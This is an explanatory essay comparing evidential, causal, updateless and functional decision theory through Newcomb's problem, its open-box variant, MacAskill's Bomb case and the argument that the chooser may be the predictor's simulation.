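# Evidential and causal decision theory when agents can see the facts or foresee their own choices

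## The two theories and choice over time

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. In nearly every version, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act, so it ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they bring about and holds fixed whatever they cannot influence.

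The two theories agree about most choices. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that she should not study because, pass or fail, she will have more fun if she doesn't. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. She has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. A pass is worth 1 without the fun and 5 with it, and a fail is worth −8 without the fun and −2 with it. Studying then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Both theories recommend studying, because it is both a cause and a sign of passing. They disagree only when an act is a sign of something good that it does not help cause.

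### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor, a being or device that is usually right about what agents will choose, forecast this agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing and left the box empty if it foresaw two-boxing. The agent knows all of this and cares only about the money. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box.

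| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. An evidentialist, a follower of EDT, works out what each act would indicate:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

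So she takes one box. A causalist, a follower of CDT, instead compares the options within each column of the table. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one whether or not the million is there, so he takes both.

The two sums have a common form:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(A, K)  (EDT)

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)  (CDT)

A is an act open to the agent. K is a causal situation, a full specification of how the outcomes the agent cares about depend causally on the acts available now. Newcomb's problem has two causal situations. In one, the opaque box is full, so one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. In the other, it is empty, so one-boxing would yield $0 and two-boxing $1,000. The value to the agent of doing A in K is u(A, K), and Σ means the sum over every K. P(K) is the agent's probability that K obtains. P(K | A) is the probability of K conditional on A, which is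 the probability of K and A together divided by the probability of A.

The "| A" is the only difference between the two theories. Let p be the causalist's probability that the million is in the box. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. The evidentialist's probability depends on the act. It is 0.99 on the supposition that she one-boxes and 0.01 on the supposition that she two-boxes. The sure $1,000 is a thousandth of the million, so EDT favours one-boxing whenever the million is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by more than 0.001. A predictor who is right 50.1% of the time is accurate enough for this.

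David Lewis, whose version of CDT uses the second formula, called causal situations "dependency hypotheses". Other causalists, including Allan Gibbard and William Harper, instead used the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to take both boxes, I would get $1,000". Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives an example in which this approach misvalues a bet. Someone offers you a $1 bet on a coin toss for $100, so you will lose either $99 or $100 if you accept. If there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true, so both get probability zero and the formula values the bet at $0, the same as declining it. Lewis's version avoids this problem because his causal situations only have to specify the chance of each outcome given each act. The versions agree when every act has a determinate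 outcome, as in the case of the boxes.

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people split about evenly over what it is. Professional philosophers were still split in a 2020 survey, with 39% favouring two boxes and 31% one. The case for one box rests mostly on the arithmetic above, along with the observation that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million. The case for two boxes is more varied. The textbook chapter repeats Nozick's argument about a friend who helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would pay better. She will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent can take both without waiting for the signal. Arguably, the same reasoning applies even if there is no such friend. Lewis objected that EDT recommends "managing the news", which means choosing in order to get good news about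 things one cannot control.

### Learning, planning and keeping to the plan

So far the agent has chosen once, without seeing the relevant facts, but most of the hard cases add an observation. The standard rule for revising probabilities after learning some evidence E is conditionalisation, which sets the new probability of any claim to its old probability conditional on E. Suppose a woman thinks rain is 40% likely and knows that the forecast is right four times in five, on wet and dry days alike. Her probability of rain together with a rainy forecast is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and her probability of a dry day with a rainy forecast is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. When she reads a rainy forecast, her probability of rain rises to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%.

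She could also have decided before reading the forecast, by choosing a policy, which is a rule that fixes an act for each thing she might observe. One policy is "umbrella if the forecast is rain, none if it is dry." With two possible forecasts and two acts, she has four policies, and she can rank them using the probabilities she has at that point. An agent is dynamically consistent when the plan she judges best beforehand agrees with the choices she judges best when the time comes.

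With umbrellas this agreement is automatic, and it helps to see why. Write π for a policy and π(E) for the act it prescribes after observation E. The expected utility of the policy is

Σ P(E) · [ Σ P(K | E) · u(π(E), K) ]

where the outer sum runs over the possible observations and the inner one over the causal situations. The part in square brackets is just the expected utility of the act π(E) to someone who has conditionalised on E. Since what she does after one forecast has no bearing on the terms for the other, she maximises the whole by maximising each bracket separately. The best policy is therefore made up of the acts that will look best at the time.

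The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes two results that make conditionalisation look compulsory. Brian Skyrms showed that if a forward-looking maximiser of expected utility plans to revise her beliefs other than by conditionalising, she will take a sure loss in some specially contrived sequence of choices. Peter Hammond argued that an agent can count on being able to carry out whichever plan she judges best at the start only if she both maximises expected utility and conditionalises.

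The argument for automatic agreement can fail when a predictor is involved. It assumes that P(E) and P(K | E) stay the same whichever policy the agent adopts. A policy about carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the weather, but a predictor fills boxes according to what it expects the agent to do. If the agent settles on a policy before the predictor examines her, the policy helps to cause the forecast. If she settles on it afterwards, it is still evidence of the forecast, and an evidentialist will count it. Either way, the probabilities vary with the policy, so the sum no longer splits into independent brackets, and the best policy may prescribe an act that looks bad when the time comes.

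Philosophers disagree about what an agent should do when she expects a later choice to go against her present plan, and a simple example shows how their main answers differ. Tom has a train at six tomorrow morning. He would most like to have one drink with his friends and be home by ten. Failing that, he would rather stay in than be out until one. But he knows that at ten, in good company, he will want to stay out.

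If Tom chooses myopically (or "naïvely"), he picks the best evening on his list, goes out intending to leave at ten, and gets home at one. If he is a sophisticated chooser, he takes into account what he expects to choose later. He expects that if he goes out for one drink he will stay late, whatever he plans, so he compares a late night with a night in, and stays in. He might do better still by binding himself, which means fixing a later choice now so that his later self cannot depart from it. For example, he could ask his sister to come and drag him out at ten. If Tom is resolute, he goes out and leaves at ten because that was the plan, even though a fresh calculation at ten favours another round.

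Resolute Tom has the best evening by the standards he held at seven, and he needs no help from his sister. It is less clear whether his conduct makes sense at ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against one's own preferences seems to defy the notion of a preference. If Tom values keeping to his decisions, that value belongs in his ranking of the outcomes, and he then prefers to leave. The encyclopedia suggests that defenders of resolute choice, such as Edward McClennen, may be thinking of cases where the later "choice" is not really open. It also points out that they do not mean their advice for agents whose attitudes have changed along the way, as Tom's have by ten. Predictor problems avoid this complication because the agent wants money throughout, and what changes is the information or the moment of choosing.

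Newcomb's problem already contains such a case. Suppose a causalist hears about the game a week before the predictor examines him. A firm commitment to one-boxing would then cause the predictor to fill the box with 99% probability, so by CDT's own formula the commitment is worth $990,000, against $11,000 for remaining a two-boxer. He should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to bind himself. Once the predictor has either filled the box or left it empty, the same formula puts two-boxing $1,000 ahead. Causalists accept both verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the position that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, although the act of one-boxing is itself irrational. The position is coherent, but it means that a causalist who had no chance to prepare must forgo an outcome that he would have paid up to $979,000 to secure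 in advance.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

That discomfort is the source of the best-known argument against CDT. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis reported it as a taunt in which the one-boxers, who have their millions, ask the two-boxers, who have their thousands, why they aren't rich if they're so smart.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, states the taunt as an inference to the best explanation. Agents who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem end up richer on average than agents who follow CDT. The one-boxer claims that the best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not. Wells doesn't argue directly from the premises that one-boxing has the higher expected return and that rational choice means maximising expected return. He points out that "expected return" here is the same quantity as V(A), so that argument would assume EDT in order to prove it.

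Causalists reject the explanation. They say the predictor gave one-boxers and two-boxers different opportunities. A one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 would have got $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, and a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would have got nothing by taking only one. Lewis wrote that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He suggested saying that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, so that nobody thinks the choice causes the prize. The textbook chapter compares this to air travel, where people in business class are richer than people in economy but didn't get rich by upgrading.

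Wells's own illustration, which he calls Bluecomb, stays closer to the original. The boxes are the same, but the predictor is replaced by a highly reliable observer, who looked at the agent yesterday and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judged that the agent had blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, plays once a month and always takes one box. Green, who has green eyes, also plays monthly and always takes both. Blue collects $1,000,000 each time and Green collects $1,000. Yet Blue gives up $1,000 every time, while Green could not have done better. Even if blue-eyed people tend to one-box, their wealth is plainly a bad argument that one-boxing is the rational choice in Bluecomb, because the money depends on eye color. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem works from a brain scan, and fills the box for people with some neural trait that one-boxers usually have and two-boxers usually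 lack. Wells concludes that one-boxers are rich for the same sort of reason as Blue.

He accepts some arguments from wealth to rationality. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and one player takes the box free while another insists on paying $3,000 for it. The first gains $1,000 a round on average and the second loses $2,000. Both had the same opportunities, so the difference in their fortunes reflects the quality of their choices. He objects that players in Newcomb's problem don't have the same opportunities.

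Lewis, a firm two-boxer, thought the reply would not work against someone who was not already a causalist. He had hoped to show that a good enough predictor could impoverish rational agents whatever rationality turned out to be, so that one-boxers would have to admit that their wealth proved nothing. To test this, he imagined a predictor who leaves the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by the standard of EDT, but no such game is possible. Suppose one-boxing is irrational by that standard. Then the predictor fills the box for one-boxers, so one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, and EDT recommends it. The same reasoning rules out two-boxing as the irrational choice. If neither choice is irrational, the predictor never leaves a million, and one-boxing is irrational because it gives up a free $1,000. An evidentialist who knows how the predictor works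 can therefore never expect, when she chooses, that the choice her own theory condemns will make her rich. She doesn't need the causalist's excuse and has no reason to accept it, a result Lewis called a standoff.

A later blog post, also called *Why ain'cha rich?*, traces the disagreement to when two people count as facing the same choice. It discusses a book by the evidentialist Arif Ahmed, who grants that two-boxing is best given what is actually in the boxes but considers this irrelevant. For Ahmed, people face the same choice when they have the same information, and among those people one-boxers end up richer. Causalists compare only people for whom the facts outside their control are the same. Two-boxers end up richer among people with a full box, and also among people with an empty one. The post concludes that neither side can defend its way of sorting people without assuming its own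 theory, so "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question. The abstract of *Richness and rationality* also denies that the argument settles anything about CDT. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, tries to give causalists a link between riches and good choices by treating the creation of wealth over the long run, rather than its possession, as the symptom of rationality. "Always" may be too strong, given the coin and the $3,000, where any sensible way of sorting the players gives the same result, but the charge looks right for Newcomb's problem. It would also apply to causalists if they argued this way from the games in which evidentialists predictably end up poorer.

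Wells mentions only in a footnote that EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb. Blue and Green already know their own eye colour, so their choice gives them no further evidence about what the observer saw. If a player did not know her eye colour and believed that one-boxers mostly have blue eyes, one-boxing would be very good news for her, and EDT would recommend it. Once she learned her eye colour, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, whichever colour it was. CDT would recommend taking both boxes before and after she learned it.

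Evidentialists have used the same mechanism in their own defence. Suppose that smoking did not cause cancer, but that a gene caused both cancer and the desire to smoke. In the textbook chapter's example, the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and the harm of cancer is −10, with an 80% chance of cancer for smokers and 20% for everyone else. Under EDT, smoking then has an expected value of −7 and abstaining −2, so a person should give up a harmless pleasure. According to the "tickle defence", such a gene would work through a craving that the person can feel. Once she notices the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the gene, so EDT permits her to smoke. Ellery Eells extended the idea to Newcomb's problem. He argued that an agent who knows the beliefs and desires that produce both her choice and the forecast should find that her choice gives her no further evidence about the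 forecast, and should take both boxes. Critics answer that real agents may not know their own beliefs and desires so well, or may not know how these lead to the choice.

Learning a single fact before choosing can lead an evidentialist to take two boxes instead of one, and causal decision theory's advice can depend on whether the predictor has already acted. An agent who thinks ahead will foresee these reversals. This section covers how each theory's advice changes when the agent learns something before acting, and whether the agent would have wanted beforehand to follow that advice.

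## Newcomb's problem with both boxes open

In this version, both of the predictor's boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether one holds $1 million before she decides what to take. The other still holds $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit this version to Gary Drescher and use it to argue against both EDT and CDT. Followers of either theory take both boxes, and nearly all of them find the million missing.

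### The predictor's rule

The predictor puts the million in the prize box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if she saw both boxes full. What she would do if she saw an empty prize box does not affect the prediction. An agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million will usually find the prize box empty, in which case she never faces the choice that the predictor considered.

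Some authors use a simpler rule, on which the million is there if and only if the predictor expects the agent to take one box. With closed boxes the two rules are equivalent. With open boxes the prediction determines what the agent sees, which may determine what she does. Suppose her policy is to take both boxes if the prize box is full and only the prize box if it is empty. If the predictor expects her to take one box, it fills the prize box, and she takes both. If it expects her to take both, it leaves the prize box empty, and she takes one. Either prediction is false, however good the predictor is. Under the opposite policy (one box if full, both if empty), either prediction comes true, so the simpler rule does not determine whether she gets the million.

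In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli argue that in a well-posed problem the prediction must depend on the agent's policy, not her act. They point out that the difficulty arises even without backward causation. Suppose we claim only that the prize box is full in 99% of the cases where she takes one box and empty in 99% of the cases where she takes both. This statistical claim is still false of an agent who always does the opposite of what the predictor expects. Christopher Meacham avoided the problem by barring agents from such policies. No ban is needed if the rule for filling the prize box depends on what she would do on seeing it full, because every policy specifies that.

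| Policy | Prize box, if the predictor is right | Average winnings at 99% reliability | Prize box under the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, whatever she sees | Full | $990,000 | Full |
| One box if full, both if empty | Full | $990,010 | Either prediction comes true |
| Both boxes, whatever she sees | Empty | $11,000 | Empty |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | Empty | $10,010 | No prediction comes true |

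An agent who takes both boxes whatever she sees averages $11,000, the same as a two-boxer with closed boxes. An agent who takes one box only when it is full averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. She averages $10 more than the policy in the top row because she gets $1,000 in the 1% of cases where the predictor misjudges her.

### Why evidentialists now take both boxes

A causalist takes both boxes for the same reason as when the prize box was closed. It is the evidentialist who changes her mind. With the prize box closed, she took it alone because the million was more probable given that choice. Once she can see the million, the probability that it is there is 1 given either choice, and her formula gives:

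- One box: 1 × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000
- Both boxes: 1 × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000

If she sees that the prize box is empty, she gets $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. She takes both whether the prize box is full or empty, and her calculation is the same as the causalist's. Knowing one's eye colour had the same effect in Wells's Bluecomb. To make this calculation, she must give each act some probability, however small, because she cannot condition on an act she is certain not to perform.

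*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) works through the change with smaller sums. Mary's prize box holds $10 or nothing, the other box holds $1, and the predictor is 90% reliable. Before she sees the contents, EDT values taking only the prize box at $9 and taking both at $2. After she sees them, it values taking both at $1 more, whatever the prize box holds. Arntzenius counts it against EDT that mere information should produce a reversal Mary can foresee. This reversal is also why an evidentialist would pay not to look. A causalist ranks the options the same way before and after looking.

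The predictor foresees that evidentialists and causalists would take both boxes on seeing the million, so it leaves the prize box empty for them 99 times in 100. In the closed-box game, evidentialists could point out that they end up richer than causalists. In the open-box game, both average $11,000, while people who would leave the $1,000 even when they can see the million average about $990,000.

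### Choosing the policy instead of the act

An agent can get the larger sum by updateless choice, which means following the policy that was best by her probabilities before the observation, whatever she has since observed. MacDermott and colleagues credit the idea to Wei Dai, who proposed it in 2009. For the open boxes, the value of a policy π is

W(π) = P(full | π) · u(π(full), full) + P(empty | π) · u(π(empty), empty)

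where π(full) is the act that the policy prescribes on seeing a full prize box. An evidentialist or causalist who has seen the million sets the probability of "full" to 1 and drops the other term. An updateless agent keeps both terms. She therefore compares $990,010 with $11,000 even while she is looking at the million, and she leaves the $1,000 where it is. She doesn't doubt her eyes. She uses the observation to find out which part of her policy to carry out, but she does not use it to revise the probabilities by which she ranks policies.

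Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced, reaches the same choice by a slightly different route. An agent who follows it chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. In their illustration, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both add 6,288 and 1,048. Both will display 7,336, although neither affects the other, and it would be a mistake to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stayed the same. In their view, a good predictor is related to the agent as one calculator is to the other, because it has an accurate model of how she decides. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence". A merely statistical correlation, such as both calculators happening to be pink, does not count, because painting one green would not change the other.

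The rule, in their notation, is to choose the act a that maximises

E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]

V is the value of the outcome and E its expectation. P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for what she has observed, and G for a graph of what depends on what. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision procedure given all three. The operator "do", which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it and leaves everything else unchanged. A causalist can use the same operator, but he applies it to his physical act and conditions on what he has seen. In FDT the agent does not condition on x. She uses it to identify which variable to set, either her procedure's output on seeing a full prize box or its output on seeing an empty one.

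Yudkowsky and Soares work through the calculation for an agent called Fiona. She sees the million and considers the two outputs her procedure might have for that observation. If the output is "one box", the predictor is 99% likely to have foreseen it and filled the prize box, and she gets $1,000,000. In the other 1% of cases, she sees an empty prize box instead and takes both boxes for $1,000. The average is $990,010. If the output is "both boxes", the prize box is full only when the predictor has made a mistake, and the average is $11,000. So Fiona takes one box. She believes that if she were the sort of agent to take both boxes here, she would probably have found the prize box empty, but she does not believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

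Yudkowsky and Soares give several arguments for Fiona's choice to take one box, and rely most on the argument that she ends up rich. They also note that an evidentialist and a causalist, if warned early enough, would both bind themselves to take one box on seeing the million. They think that if the binding is rational, so is acting predictably as though one had bound oneself, which saves the cost of the binding. They then compare the game with Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker stranded in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once he is safe in the city. The payoffs have the same structure, yet many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people answer differently because of how the stories are told, and conclude that intuitions about such cases deserve little trust.

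### Updatelessness and logical dependence

FDT departs from CDT in two ways. It ranks outputs without conditioning on the observation, and it replaces causal dependence with a broader, partly logical kind. MacDermott and colleagues show which departure is responsible for the difference in the open-box game. They use a mechanised causal graph, which is an ordinary causal diagram with an extra variable for the mechanism behind each event. The events here are the prediction, the agent's decision and her payoff. The mechanism behind the decision is her decision rule, which for a single choice is the same as her policy.

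Arrows run from the decision rule to the decision, and also (by way of the predictor's method) to the prediction. The prediction and the decision both have arrows to the payoff. With open boxes there is one more, from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees what the predictor has done. The theories differ in how they use the diagram:

- An evidentialist conditions on her decision. With closed boxes, the decision gives her information about her rule, and so about the prediction and the payoff. With open boxes she also conditions on the prediction, which blocks that route, and only the direct effect of her decision on the payoff remains.
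- A causalist intervenes on the decision. This cuts the arrow from his rule to his decision, so the decision carries no information about the prediction whether the boxes are open or closed.
- An agent who follows FDT intervenes on her decision rule and does not condition on the prediction. Changing the rule changes the prediction as well as the decision, and both affect her payoff.

MacDermott and colleagues find that to take only one box, the agent must both evaluate decision rules instead of decisions and stop conditioning on what she has seen. Evaluating rules is not enough by itself, because an agent who conditions on seeing the million will count it as certain under every rule, and the best rule is then to take both boxes. With both changes, she takes one box even if the only dependence she recognises is ordinary physical causation.

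The logical notion of dependence makes a difference in another game, the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate, and the two players run identical programs. Combining the two departures in every way gives six theories:

| Theory | Closed boxes | Open boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
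| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the open-boxes column, an agent takes both boxes under the three theories that update and one box under the three updateless theories. So a person can agree with the policy-chooser about this game without taking a view on logical dependence.

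A causalist need not accept one-boxing just because a version of CDT recommends it. The diagram puts the agent's decision rule before the prediction, which is reasonable if she had the rule when the predictor examined her. But by the time she faces the boxes, the rule she had then is in the past, like the prediction, so she cannot now intervene on it, in the causalist's sense of "can". Updateless CDT ranks rules by what they would have caused, and the causalist will ask why that ranking should govern a choice the agent makes afterwards.

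FDT's notion of dependence raises further problems. A causalist can in principle learn what his acts cause by experiment, assigning acts at random to similar agents and recording the results, and a follower of updateless CDT could do the same with policies. MacDermott and colleagues observe that nobody can yet describe a corresponding experiment for FDT. An agent who follows FDT has to consider what would be true if her procedure, a fixed piece of mathematics, had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and call working out such dependencies from observation perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They add that people seem to do it tolerably well when they think about how others will predict them.

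MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that FDT has deeper problems. A predictor does not have to model the agent's reasoning. It might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or that the agent can never resist a green box. FDT should then treat the correlation as merely statistical and recommend two-boxing, as it would in most of the ways Newcomb's problem could arise. MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which procedure a physical system is running. Suppose a foreign calculator displays a minus sign wherever ours displays none, and none wherever ours displays one. It may be computing the negative of each sum, or the ordinary sum in a country where the minus sign means "positive". He thinks that only a convention about the symbols could settle which, and that the same holds for a predictor's simulation of an agent. If so,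 FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

These objections apply to FDT's account of dependence, not to updateless choice itself. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT, which needs only correlations between policies and outcomes, is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. They find that the two differ only in problems whose coherence philosophers already question.

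### Does the predictor merely reward irrationality?

Arntzenius calls people "insane" if they would take only the prize box even after seeing what both boxes contain. The predictor rewards them for it, and everyone can foresee that they will end up richer than evidentialists and causalists, but he thinks this hardly shows that they are more rational. He uses the game to answer the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against CDT. If being richer proved one-boxers right when the prize box was closed, it would also prove the insane right when it is open, which neither evidentialists nor causalists want to accept.

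Arif Ahmed, an evidentialist, can avoid this difficulty because he groups people by the information they have when they choose. An agent who sees an empty prize box cannot get the million whatever she does, so by her own evidence she loses nothing by taking both boxes. Among people who see the same contents, those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more. In the blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*, Wolfgang Schwarz points out that defenders of FDT group people differently, treating someone who sees a million and someone who sees an empty box as facing the same problem. He does not know how they would justify this in general. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he thinks their account is wrong.

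This leaves the evidentialist in an awkward position. To explain why the people who leave the $1,000 are richer, she has to say that they had better options and chose badly among them. The causalist said nearly the same about her when the prize box was closed. The only difference is that the person with the better options can now see that she has them, and EDT and CDT disagree partly about whether that matters.

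Yudkowsky and Soares reject the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality. They accept that some games are unfair, such as one that rewards people for choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, or one that punishes them for following CDT. The results of such games would not show which theory is better. But the predictor in the open-box game rewards everyone who would leave the $1,000, for whatever reason. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it, and they know of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. They admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. For example, if someone keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, the outcome depends only on behaviour, but Fiona always loses and others need not.

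With open boxes, the game is fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense only if "behaviour" also includes what an agent would have done if she had seen the million. Most people who take both boxes do so when the prize box is empty, and Fiona would do the same in that case. The reward depends on a disposition that most of them never get to show. Someone who thinks rationality is about acts, not dispositions, can therefore agree that the game is fair but deny that it tests rationality.

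### Bomb

An agent who gives up $1,000 but still leaves with $1 million sacrifices little. A small change to the predictor's rule makes the policy-chooser's position harder to accept. Suppose the predictor fills the prize box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it empty. The best policy is then to take both boxes when the prize box is full and only the prize box when it is empty, which averages 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990. But one time in a hundred, an agent who follows this policy sees that the prize box is empty, takes only that box and gets nothing, even though taking both would have yielded $1,000.

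MacAskill's example has this structure, with much higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor, long dead, simulated her to find out which box she would choose. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right, and otherwise put nothing in Left. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It also left a note explaining that it predicted Right and so put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

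EDT and CDT recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking Left. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for her as losing L dollars. If her procedure outputs "Left" on reading such a note, the simulation almost certainly did too, so she meets a bomb only when the predictor has erred, at an expected cost of L × 10⁻²⁴ dollars. If it outputs "Right", she pays $100 almost every time. "Left" is therefore the better output unless L is more than 10²⁶. Under FDT, the same reasoning applies even when she is reading the note. Updateless versions of EDT and CDT also recommend Left, so giving up FDT's notion of dependence does not avoid the case.

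MacAskill objects to this with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory has to respect this principle, since without uncertainty there is nothing for expected utility to average over. FDT violates it in Bomb, and he considers the result worse than any implausible advice EDT or CDT gives.

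Defenders of FDT reply that the example focuses on a case that almost never happens. Of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, all but about one find no bomb there and save $100. The agent in MacAskill's story is the exception, and in FDT's terms she is following a policy that has served nearly everyone like her. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues more generally that critics accept the premise that the predictor and the agent depend on the same decision procedure, then judge the choice as if they did not.

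The principle rules out not only taking the bomb but also leaving the $1,000 beside a visible million and paying the driver once the hitchhiker is safe. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?*, finds the principle attractive but does not think violating it is decisive. He argues that it also underlies the case for two-boxing when the prize box is closed. Anyone who could see inside would be certain of the payoffs, so by the principle she should take both boxes whatever she saw, which is what the friend who helped fill them was going to signal. Someone who takes only the closed box is already refusing to do what she knows she would do if she could see inside.

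The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* offers a reply that concedes more. It suggests that people would accept the advice more easily if its defenders stopped presenting it as a theory of rational choice. On this account, the agent has a separate reason to cooperate with her past self, who would have wanted her to be someone who takes Left. The practical recommendations stay the same. Carlsmith similarly suspects that the dispute is partly about words, because everyone agrees that it is good to be the kind of person who pays the driver, and the argument is over whether to call paying rational. He also thinks that such cases can produce real conflict in the person choosing.

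Taking Left may well be the best policy, and MacAskill can grant that. His objection concerns someone who is reading the note now and has nothing further to gain from having been the kind of agent who takes Left. She may never have made a plan about boxes and bombs. Carlsmith raises a difficulty for updateless choice that is especially serious here. Updateless choice needs a standpoint from which to rank the policies, and there may have been no moment when she knew about the game but not what was in the box. If she has to imagine such a standpoint, it is unclear how much of her other knowledge she should also set aside. If she takes Left, she burns to death for the sake of probabilities she may never have held. Most people will think that is worse than losing $100, and the arithmetic in favour of Left, though correct, does not show that they are confused.

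### Whether the agent might be the simulation

There is also an argument that a causalist should take one box without giving up CDT. Carlsmith, who disagrees with it, finds versions in work by Scott Aaronson and Andrew Critch and sets it out for the closed-box game. Suppose the predictor forecasts the agent's choice by running a very accurate simulation of her. The simulated agent must be unable to tell that she is simulated. Otherwise she could take one box, causing the predictor to supply the million, and the real agent, knowing she was real, could take both. So anyone facing the boxes should give some probability, say 50%, to being the simulation. If she is, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty.

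Carlsmith works out the causalist's sums for an agent who is 99% confident that she would take one box in either role, and who cares only about how much money the real agent gets:

| | If she is the simulation | If she is real | Average at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,010 | $990,000 | $995,005 |
| Take both boxes | $10 | $991,000 | $495,505 |

If the agent is real, taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more, as CDT holds. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the real agent to find $1 million. The causalist therefore takes one box because of what that choice may cause.

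The argument carries over to open boxes if the simulated agent sees a full prize box, which she must if the predictor is to learn what the agent does on seeing one. An agent who sees the million then can't tell whether the real prize box is full. Assume again that she is 99% confident of taking one box when she sees the million, and that she takes both when the prize box is empty. If she is the simulation, taking one box is worth $1,000,010 to the real agent and taking both is worth $1,000. If she is real, the figures are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. If she gives each possibility a probability of 50%, taking one box averages $1,000,005 and taking both averages $501,000. Taking one box has the higher average as long as her probability of being the simulation is above about 0.1%. An evidentialist can use the argument too, since the agent's uncertainty about whether she is the simulation restores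 the link between her choice and the contents of the real box. If the agent sees an empty prize box, and knows that the predictor simulates only the sight of a full one, she can conclude that she is real and take both.

This argument for one-boxing assumes that the simulated agent cares about the real agent's winnings. If each cares only about herself, and the simulation ends as soon as she has chosen, the simulated agent gains nothing from either choice. In Carlsmith's closed-box example, an agent who is 99% confident that both versions will take both boxes then expects $5,000 from taking one box and $5,500 from taking two. Objecting that she ought to care about her counterpart would be criticizing her wants, which decision theorists usually take as given.

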